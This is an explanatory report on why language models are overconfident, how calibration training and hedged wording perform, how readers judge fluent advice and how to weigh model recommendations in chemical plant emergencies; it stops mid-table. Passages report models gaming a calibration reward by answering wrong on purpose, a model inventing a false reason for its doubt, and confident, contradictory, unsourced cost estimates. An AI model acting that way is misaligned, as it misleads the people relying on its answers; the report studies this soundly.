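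Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. Its expected score depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it says "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Kalai and co-authors propose that existing tests state a confidence threshold t in their instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, answering then has an expected score of

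p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a threshold of 50%, 3 points to 75% and 9 points to 90%. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine used right-or-wrong scoring with no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam.

The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but it explains high stated confidence less directly. The usual score ignores stated confidence, so a model that guesses and reports 25% confidence gets the same score as one that guesses and reports 99%. Such scoring rewards neither accurate nor exaggerated confidence.

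The same paper explains why some errors arise during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to arbitrary facts, such as who first measured a compound's melting point, but less well to physical properties that vary smoothly, since a model can estimate those from neighbouring values.

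Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. In its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI adds that no model can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

### The effect of preference training

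After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the standard objective, which in words is to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the starting model

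where β controls how far the model may drift. Neither term measures whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

The best-known evidence that preference training harms calibration dates from 2023, when OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after this stage on multiple-choice questions. It found that the pretrained version was well calibrated and the later version was not. But OpenAI measured the probabilities of the answer tokens, not stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites another 2023 study, which found that the stated confidence of preference-trained models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. The GPT-4 result therefore doesn't show that preference training harms the calibration of a chatbot's stated confidence.

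More recent work offers several explanations for the damage. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes two explanations from 2025. Reward models may give higher scores to confident answers whether or not they are correct, and preference training may concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that could be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to the conversational format. Models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer supplied by the user.

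Outsiders can seldom repeat the GPT-4 comparison on current commercial models, because developers rarely release the pretrained versions. More direct recent evidence comes from small open models trained with rewards for correct answers instead of preferred ones. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

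The trained model was no better than chance at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones (AUROC 0.50), so its lower ECE did not reflect better judgement. A model with 63% accuracy that always claimed 100% confidence would have the same ECE of 0.37. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions not used in the training, accuracy stayed at 39.5% while the ECE rose from 0.51 to 0.60.

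*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of rewarding small models. Rewarding only correctness generally produced the most overconfidence. In theory, this reward favours no particular confidence level, so the scoring argument alone can't explain the overconfidence.

### Ten models trained to assess themselves

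If ordinary training neglects calibration, one remedy is to train a model to predict how often it will be right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to do this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*. The models ranged from Llama 2, released in 2023, to Qwen3.5-9B, and all were small enough to train on a single graphics processor.

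The researchers used three sets of multiple-choice questions: academic questions from MMLU-Pro, medical questions from MedMCQA, and arithmetic problems they generated themselves, such as 48,213 × 87. Counting versions with four and ten options separately, there were five datasets. The models answered without written reasoning, so each question mainly tested whether a model knew the answer.

For each question, the researchers read the probability the model gave to every option and defined its accuracy as the probability it gave the correct one. This is more informative than a single right or wrong result because it shows how often the model would be right over many attempts.

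They then gave a copy of the model a small set of trainable weights and a probe, a linear formula that converts the copy's internal activations into a number from 0 to 1. Training adjusted both to minimize the squared difference between this number and the original model's accuracy. The probe made its prediction before the model answered. The added weights left the copy unable to answer questions, so it was used only to predict the original's accuracy.

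The researchers used about 90% of the questions for training. They held out the rest by whole category, such as philosophy for MMLU-Pro, ophthalmology for MedMCQA and easy multiplication for arithmetic. They chose these categories so that the models' average accuracy would be similar on the training and held-out questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy on the held-out categories, with a mean correlation of 0.04. After training, the mean was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model on every dataset. Part of the gain may come from measuring confidence with a probe instead of asking the model for a percentage, since the comparison changed both the training and the measurement method.

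### Accuracy or output consistency

A correlation of 0.73 looks like self-knowledge, but a model could achieve it without detecting its own mistakes. Output consistency might serve as a substitute for accuracy, because a competent model is usually right when it keeps choosing the same answer. Yax and colleagues calculated consistency from the option probabilities instead of asking each question repeatedly:

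Consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The result is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The following invented cases have four options each.

| Option probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the correct option, 1% on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
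| 25% on each option | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The third case can show whether a trained model has learned to predict its accuracy or its consistency. A model that predicts its accuracy should give this case very low confidence, while one that relies on consistency should give it the same high confidence as the first case. The first two cases can't distinguish these models because accuracy and consistency are both higher in the first case than in the second.

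On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high both on questions the model reliably answered correctly and on many it reliably got wrong, so plotting confidence against accuracy produced a U shape. Confidence never fell below 25%, the level of random guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower.

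On the held-out arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). To find out why, Yax and colleagues tested each trained model on all five datasets. The table gives the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over the models. Positive values mean that confidence followed accuracy more closely.

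| Training questions | Test questions | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic and medical | −0.14 |
| Academic or medical | Held-out topics from the same dataset | −0.12 |
| Academic or medical | All five datasets | −0.13 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence because they describe the same trained models. They predicted their accuracy on arithmetic, but when the subject changed, their confidence tracked how consistent their answers were. Philosophy is much further from biology or engineering than easy multiplication is from the easy addition and harder multiplication in the training set. Even on arithmetic, the models may have learned only how well they do on that kind of problem.

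The researchers also measured how similar each of 38,581 test questions was to the nearest training questions. The less similar a question was, the closer the model's confidence tended to be to its consistency rather than its accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so similarity explains only about a quarter of the variation between questions.

The models' confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical datasets, it later matched accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the held-out topics. The models had in effect memorised how accurately they answered particular questions.

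When Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network, confidence still followed consistency, but its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. This suggests that the original probe did not follow consistency only because it read the last layer, from which the option probabilities are calculated. With the middle probe, distance from the training questions hardly mattered (a correlation of 0.07), because confidence followed consistency nearly everywhere.

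The difference in correlation is modest, and trained confidence was still far more informative on unfamiliar topics than the models' original confidence statements. The study also provides little information about the average level of confidence, which correlation does not measure. The unfamiliar topics were missing from the calibration training but still within the scientific record, since all the questions had known answers.

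### The same wrong answer every time

Widely varying answers can warn that a model is unreliable, but output consistency gives no warning when the model is consistently wrong. Suppose the model in ThermoQA whose enthalpy for supercritical water was 27% too low gave the same figure in all ten attempts. A confidence figure that tracked consistency would be close to 100%, even though the model's accuracy was zero. An engineer who repeated the question to check the answer would be falsely reassured in the same way.

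Confidence may fall too little on unfamiliar questions because the model has learned to base it on how consistent its answers are. Suppose a model answers every question consistently and is right on 90% of familiar questions but only 55% of extrapolated ones. Training on the familiar questions would teach it to give consistent answers 90% confidence. It would then be calibrated on familiar questions but overconfident by 35 percentage points on extrapolated ones. The overconfidence would be smaller if its answers became less consistent as they became less accurate, because its confidence would then fall too.

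Yax and colleagues suggest that such errors may be undetectable from inside the model. Training text contains falsehoods, and a model may be as confident in a false claim as in a true one, with the same internal signal for both. Detecting the error would then require outside evidence, such as a measurement or a calculation with property software. Conformal prediction uses such evidence, but its guarantee holds only for questions similar to those already checked.

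### Rewards for accurate confidence

Other methods train the model to answer and state its confidence at the same time. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness. With y for the outcome (1 or 0) and c for the stated confidence,

Reward = y − (c − y)²

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the chance of being right is p, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, which gives an expected reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

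If the Brier penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score better by answering wrong on purpose. With the penalty alone, a wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a perfect score, and when Tan and colleagues trained a small model this way, its accuracy fell almost to zero. Keeping the reward for correctness but doubling the penalty gives a calibrated model an expected reward of p(2p − 1), where p is its chance of being correct. This is negative when p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which gives a reward of zero. In one of Tan and colleagues' datasets, this change reduced accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which lowers accuracy but can keep calibration error low.

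Damani and colleagues avoided this problem with their balanced reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing relevant paragraphs from some of them so that the model couldn't answer every question from the text. They prompted it to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. They then tested it on six other datasets.

| Test set | Accuracy (%) | ECE before training | ECE, correctness reward | ECE, calibration reward | AUROC, calibration reward |
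|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 62.1 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 60.8 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45.4 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.3 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.3 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
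| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Average of the six new sets | 56.2 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The accuracy figures are for the model trained with the calibration reward. This model and the one trained only for correctness both gave a wrong name when asked who won an oceanography award in 2018. The calibration-trained model stated 25% confidence in its answer, and the other stated 100%.

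Two other model families also improved on the new datasets. Average ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.20 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.28 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. The reward contributed more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the trained Qwen2.5 model's average ECE was 0.26, compared with 0.39 for a model trained only for correctness, even when that model was prompted to write the analysis.

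*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its final answer.

### How much transfers to new domains

The calibration reward halved the average expected calibration error (ECE) on six datasets absent from training, but the error there was still seven times as high as on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement could come from a general reduction in confidence rather than better judgment of unfamiliar questions. If the model had given every answer 62% confidence, which was its accuracy on HotpotQA, its average ECE on the six datasets would have been about 0.24, almost as low as the 0.21 it achieved.

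The results for individual datasets show a hard-easy effect. The model was right only 12% of the time on SimpleQA, so most of its calibration error of 0.34 must be overconfidence. On CommonsenseQA, where 91% of the answers were right, most of the error must be underconfidence. Training made calibration worse on CommonsenseQA because the original model was almost perfectly calibrated there.

But the training did more than lower confidence uniformly. The average AUROC on the new datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.68, nearly as high as on HotpotQA itself, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.59 to 0.71. This is the best evidence that some ability to separate right answers from wrong ones carries over to new subjects.

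That ability was weakest on the scientific questions. On GPQA the ECE fell from 0.51 to 0.16, but the AUROC was only 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.60. The model's confidence on science questions was lower overall, but it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Training on mathematics instead of HotpotQA produced a similar result, with an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.57. An engineer could trust such a model's average confidence more than before, but would still have to check nearly every answer.

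Damani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict whether answers from the model trained for correctness were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the new datasets, and its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58. When the subject changed, this separate model lost more of its ability to rank answers than the model that assessed its own answers. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty and using the same internal representations to answer and to assess the answer may help confidence transfer.

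Damani and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Yax and colleagues. Confidence based on output consistency would carry over to new subjects and usually rank answers better than chance, but it would miss errors that a model makes consistently. Damani and colleagues didn't test whether their model relied on consistency, so this is only a possible explanation for their results. On unfamiliar datasets, the model often gave high confidence to contradictory answers in separate attempts at the same question, and its average confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%. Comparing the attempts would have exposed some of these errors, so the stated confidence can't have followed consistency closely in every case.

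The two studies also used different kinds of task. Yax and colleagues excluded written reasoning, which may help a model notice a missing fact or a doubtful step. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may generalise better. In Busch and colleagues' tests of molecular properties, GPT-6 Astra's stated uncertainty matched the size of its errors on values that no model could recall.

None of the training experiments used extrapolated questions. A fair test would score a trained model's confidence on experiments published after its knowledge cutoff and on equally hard familiar questions. It should also separately count the questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time. If confidence fell on those questions too, the model would have learned to detect errors that can't be detected by checking whether its answers are consistent.

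## How readers judge fluent technical advice

Training a model to estimate its own accuracy helps readers only if they see the estimate. Most chatbot advice comes without a probability, so readers have to infer the model's confidence from the wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models favour decisive answers and seldom use words such as "possibly". When models rated their confidence in their explanations, the ratings averaged 94%, regardless of how good the explanations were.

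### Readers' confidence and the model's own

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from the text alone. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, but the models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, are older. The 301 participants were native English speakers in the United States, mostly without expertise in the subjects.

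Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini answered quiz questions from TriviaQA. The researchers calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities and never showed it to the participants.

In the first experiment, 122 people saw the models' default explanations. In the second, 179 people saw nine styles of explanation, which combined three openings ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure") with three lengths (long, short, or only the opening and the answer). The table gives the ECE, with AUROC in brackets.

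| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers, default explanations | Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 (0.75) | 0.264 (0.59) | 0.150 (0.69) |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 (0.75) | 0.291 (0.60) | 0.225 (0.65) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 (0.78) | 0.165 (0.59) | 0.111 (0.69) |

With default explanations, readers were mostly overconfident in the multiple-choice answers. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers spread the questions about evenly across levels of model confidence, which lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 85% on a larger sample to 63%. A reader who knew the model's usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. But the selection can't explain the low AUROCs. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and readers received hardly any of that information.

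The results for matched wording come from a simulation. In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues chose the style of each explanation without regard to the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched a confidence of up to 65% and "sure" a confidence above 75%. They chose these thresholds because they gave the best results on the same data, which makes the method look better. Across all the thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an average ECE of 0.203 and an average AUROC of 0.649, a smaller improvement over the default explanations than the chosen thresholds gave.

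Better calibration did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording helped them see when to doubt the model, but they didn't know enough to correct it. An engineer who doubted the model could look up the answer or run a test, but the experiment allowed neither.

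### Length and invented reasons

Readers were most confident when GPT-3.5 gave long explanations (median 115 words), less confident when it gave short ones (median 34 words), and least confident when it gave no reasons. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The mean AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements without reasons, a difference that chance could explain.

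A language model can also give a false reason for its doubt. In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity immediately after they collide and stick together. When prompted to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible for carts stuck together. A reader can take such a hedge as a warning but shouldn't rely on the reason given for it.

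*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures the harm from persuasive explanations as

False trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

If a reader accepted all 100 of the hypothetical model's extrapolated answers, 45 of which were wrong, false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) would be 45%. Rejecting 25 of the wrong answers and accepting the other 75 would reduce it to 20/75, or 27%. In the experiment, with 25 participants per condition, people accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, and many of the accepted answers were wrong.

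Other cues have mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier findings that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can increase trust even when they support the answer poorly. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty for individual words made people agree with the model more often but did not make them better at finding errors. Marking it for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their final answers. Showing a confidence figure also carries risks. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a model's, particularly when its stated confidence was shown too.

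### Feedback, and readers with expertise

People learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how often a model's advice changed people's minds. Without feedback, the advice changed their minds 89% of the time when they were unsure of their first answer and 44% of the time when they were confident in it. When feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful, these figures were 61% and 21%.

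With extrapolated questions, readers usually can't find out whether an answer is right before they have to act on it. They are also more likely to be unsure, which is when the model was most persuasive. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), several users reported relying on intuition when they couldn't check an answer elsewhere. An engineer's intuition comes largely from familiar conditions, so it may be least useful for extrapolated questions, whose answers are the hardest to check.

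Steyvers and colleagues found no clear sign that greater expertise helps readers judge a model's answers. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their knowledge of a subject above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest. The participants were members of the public rating their own knowledge, so the result doesn't rule out better judgement among specialists.

Most studies closer to engineering and science have not measured whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chatbot with a graphical display as decision support for industrial tasks, but measured how far people intended to rely on the system. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), most of the specialists who assessed answers about scholarly literature preferred a statement that the system lacked information over an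 unreliable answer. This preference doesn't show that they would recognise an unreliable answer that came without such a statement.

Asking a second model to judge the advice may not help. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists rated weak research ideas harshly, while language models rated almost everything acceptable.

### A vehicle that costs more than its fleet

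In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) examined the kind of document an engineer might ask a model to draft. Systems engineers, who coordinate the design of complex products, begin by writing down what the product must do and what it may cost. The study used teaching documents about Bulldog, a fictional unmanned military ground vehicle, which a team of specialists had written for the US Defense Acquisition University.

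The researchers divided the documents into about 50 passages and wrote a prompt for each. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Claude then wrote passages from a description of the vehicle and its missions. An algorithm called MAUVE scored the similarity between the models' text and the experts', with 1 meaning the two are statistically indistinguishable.

Scores were close to zero for the first two versions of the prompts and between 0.91 and 0.99 for the third. The main change in the third version was a limit on length, so the increase is weak evidence about the quality of the engineering. Two researchers therefore compared the highest-scoring set, from Claude, with the experts' text by hand, and a third researcher combined their findings.

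They identified three types of failure. The model set detailed requirements too early, such as an operating range of −20°C to 60°C where the experts had only required compliance with environmental law. It added demands that nobody had asked for or could verify. It also gave "unsubstantiated estimates", which are numbers with no calculation or source. The clearest examples are two costs, each with a threshold (the acceptable limit) and an objective (the target).

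| Cost in millions of dollars, threshold / objective | Experts | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| One vehicle | 0.60 / 0.50 | 383 / 351 |
| Total ownership | 3,500 / 3,000 | 25 / 15 |

Claude's threshold for one vehicle was about 640 times the experts' and more than the price of an F-35 fighter. Its threshold for total ownership was 1/140 of the experts'. The two figures also contradict each other, because they imply that one vehicle costs about 15 times as much as buying and maintaining the whole fleet.

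The wording gave no sign of a problem. The passages used the expected format, specified which year's dollars the figures were in, and included reasons. The stated reason for the unit cost was that it would let the military buy as many vehicles as possible within its budget. Topcu and colleagues argue that the model should have declined to give a figure or at least warned that the figure might be inaccurate.

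The prompts made a warning less likely. They told the model to write as an engineer with over 30 years' experience, banned phrases such as "as an AI language model" and asked for specific costs without supplying any cost data. Each prompt ran separately, so the model wrote the second estimate without access to the first. But an engineer who drafts a long document section by section might create much the same conditions.

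The study shows that this failure can happen, but doesn't report how often, and it doesn't cover current models. It also didn't test whether human readers would miss the errors. The experts' figures are planning targets for a vehicle that doesn't exist, so there is no true cost to measure calibration against.

Readers can still detect the contradiction without an answer key. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), readers named inconsistencies as one of the main influences on how far they relied on an answer. For example, ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, which readers can notice only if they see both statements. Repeating the question about unit cost might have produced $383 million every time, but asking for a second quantity that must be larger exposed the error.

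### Turning calibrated confidence into words

Asking a model to hedge when it is uncertain does little for calibration. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, tried this with five open models and found limited and inconsistent improvement. Their own method calculates a confidence figure first and then looks for words that convey it. The version that worked best has four steps:

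1. Ask the model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning and take the share in the largest group. If 18 answers agree, this share, μ, is 0.90.
2. Correct the share with a formula fitted to questions whose answers are known.
3. Search a list of hedging phrases for the five whose perceived confidence best matches the corrected figure. Readers interpret a word such as "probably" differently, so the list records a spread of ratings for each phrase as well as an average.
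4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of those phrases, without changing its meaning.

The correction in the second step is

μ′ = σ( w × ln[μ / (1 − μ)] + b )

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and w and b are the two fitted numbers. If the fit gave w = 0.5 and b = −0.9, a share of 0.90 would become 0.55. The method would then choose phrases that sound about 55% sure, even though nine in ten of the model's answers agreed.

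Yeh and colleagues tested how well the correction works on questions unlike those used to fit it. The table shows the calibration error that remained in the wording, calculated from their results and averaged over the five models. The error is measured with a version of ECE that allows for the spread in perceived confidence. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about supplied passages, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

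| Correction fitted on | Error on SQuAD 2.0 | Error on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The correction transferred almost perfectly between SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, but much less well from MMLU, probably because overconfidence was lower on MMLU. Before correction, agreement among the answers exceeded accuracy by 33 percentage points on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, but by only 18 on MMLU. A correction learned on MMLU was therefore too weak for the other two.

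This limitation is serious for extrapolated questions, which none of these sets contains. For the invented model, a correction that removed the 2 points of overconfidence on familiar questions would leave about 31 of the 33 points on extrapolated ones, so readers would see confident wording where doubt was needed. The method also relies on how consistent the model's answers are, so it would give confident wording to an error that the model repeats in all 20 answers.

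Even on familiar questions, how confident a rewritten answer sounded only modestly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66. Three small language models acted as the readers and rated this confidence. Their ratings largely agreed with people's on a separate set of statements (rank correlation 0.85), but the study did not test whether the new wording helped people make better judgements.

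### Recommendations without a known answer

Fitting such a correction requires questions with known answers, but in many engineering decisions, nobody may ever learn how the rejected option would have turned out. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging a recommendation by how widely it holds, which they call its epistemic warrant. They estimate it by changing the question and checking whether the model's choice changes.

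Suppose a model recommends steel over aluminium for a footbridge. The procedure would run four tests in order, and the first one that reverses the recommendation determines the result.

| Test | Example | Result if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same question | Ask ten more times | No warrant |
| Reword it without changing the decision | List aluminium first, or ask which metal is worse | No warrant |
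| Narrow the context | A footbridge beside the sea | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the context | A road bridge | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that stays the same in every test is strongly supported. A change in the recommendation can be as useful to the engineer as the rating. If the model switches to aluminium when the bridge is beside the sea, the engineer knows to find out how exposed the site is to salt.

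Vardi and Sedoc tested seven models on 100 choices from everyday life and work. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations had no warrant in 25 cases and strong warrant in 36, while Llama 3.1 8B's had no warrant in 81. Stated confidence could be a poor guide to warrant. When asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.3 70B both gave their choice 100% confidence, then changed it when the question was repeated and when it was reworded.

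In a second test, specialists assigned warrant categories to 40 further questions in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the specialists' category 60% of the time, and the weakest model's matched 30% of the time. Random assignment would match about 25%. Warrant also tended to be higher on questions where members of the public agreed with one another, with a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the seven models. But public agreement is a weak proxy for truth. For example, participants split 14 to 8 when asked whether coal or solar power has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy.

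The tests can show that a recommendation is fragile, but not that it is correct. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a model that rarely changes its answers could receive strong warrant for everything it recommends, and that a model with a systematic error will repeat it however often the question changes. They also point out that no set of tests covers every reasonable variation, and that missing one can only make the warrant look stronger than it is. The study covers choices between two options, not numerical estimates, and doesn't test whether people who see the results make better decisions. How much warrant is enough depends on how much harm acting on a wrong recommendation would cause.

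Testing a model on claims with known answers would help to expose one that holds to wrong answers when challenged. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes this test for scientific judgement and demonstrates it with a small example from organic chemistry. The user gives the model sound and faulty claims, then challenges its verdicts by appealing to authority without new evidence. The model fails if it approves a faulty claim or changes a correct verdict under pressure. A pass is less informative than a failure, because claims with established answers are familiar questions, and the model may be less reliable on the recommendation the user needs to judge.

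## Recommendations to operators of chemical plants

Automatic controllers run a chemical plant most of the time, holding temperatures, pressures and liquid levels near their targets. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) explains that plants rely on their operators when a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser invalidates the assumptions behind those controllers. If the operators can't stabilise the process, a separate safety system shuts it down.

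Operators need advice most when they have the least data. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *From Detection to Action* that plants rely on human expertise particularly where data are limited or the process behaves unexpectedly. Many alarms may also go off in quick succession, and expertise varies from shift to shift.

Some abnormal situations, such as a pump failure when a standby is available, have well-documented remedies and don't require extrapolation. But a cooling failure combined with a faulty pressure sensor may have no precedent at the plant, and a language model asked about it may have to extrapolate beyond both the plant's data and the published literature.

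### The threshold for acting

Suppose a recommendation brings a gain G if it is right and a loss L if it is wrong, both compared with not following it. If p is the chance that it is right, the expected result of following it is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

which is positive only when

p > L / (G + L)

If avoiding a shutdown saves $20,000 and damaging equipment costs $500,000, the threshold is 500,000 / 520,000, or 96.2%.

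| Chance that the recommendation is right | Expected gain | Expected loss | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | $19,400 | $15,000 | +$4,400 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $50,000 | −$32,000 |
| 55% | $11,000 | $225,000 | −$214,000 |

If a model states 97% confidence and is calibrated, following its advice gains $4,400 on average. If the operator sees the same 97% but the model's true accuracy is 55%, as it is for the invented model on extrapolated questions, following the advice loses $214,000 on average.

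Even if every recommendation proved right, an operator would need 77 of them to show with 95% confidence that the model's true success rate exceeds the 96.2% threshold. The recommendations would also have to concern problems like the new one, and few plants have had 77 similar emergencies.

The operator could have each recommendation checked before following it. At a true accuracy of 55%, the expected gain of $11,000 is about 5% of the expected loss of $225,000. Following the recommendations that passed would therefore be profitable only if the check caught more than 95% of the wrong ones, even if it rejected no right ones.

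The rule applies to the action, not to the diagnosis. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of identifying the fault and, if it does, a 90% chance of choosing the right action. If a wrong diagnosis always leads to a wrong action, the action has only an 87% chance of being right, well below the threshold.

The rule also measures every loss in money. Where people could be hurt, an operator may forbid some actions, however favourable their average result.

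### ADMITBench

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, August 2026) presents a framework for judging a language model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A model can propose a dangerous action after a correct diagnosis, and it can respond well without finding the cause, for example by asking the operator to check an instrument.

The framework converts each answer into an action record. The record contains the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence with its sources, and the checks already made. It also includes the model's authority and confidence, how to reverse the action or recover if it fails, and the information an auditor would need to trace the decision.

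The authority level determines what the model may propose:

- A0, advisory: it may explain, set priorities, recommend checks and suggest escalation, but not issue direct instructions to operate equipment.
- A1, supervised: it may propose limited corrective actions for a person to approve, if the procedure's conditions are met.
- A2, constrained autonomous: it may propose actions from a predefined set, within fixed operating limits.

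The model's authority to act can be reduced during an emergency, for example because the evidence has become unreliable, but model output stating that a stronger action is necessary is not a reason to expand it.

Software then puts the record through five pass-or-fail gates, using a file of rules and models for that plant. It doesn't use a language model to judge the record, so the same record, software and settings always give the same result.

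### A cooling failure, gate by gate

Misra and colleagues mention a loss of cooling in a reactor whose reaction gives off heat. The details below are invented to show how the gates work.

The reactor's temperature is rising. The coolant flow meter shows normal flow, but the plant has flagged the meter as unreliable. The model, which has only advisory authority, correctly diagnoses a loss of cooling. It tells the operator to open the coolant valve fully and keep feeding the reactor at the same rate, citing the flow meter as evidence that there is enough coolant.

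| Gate | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
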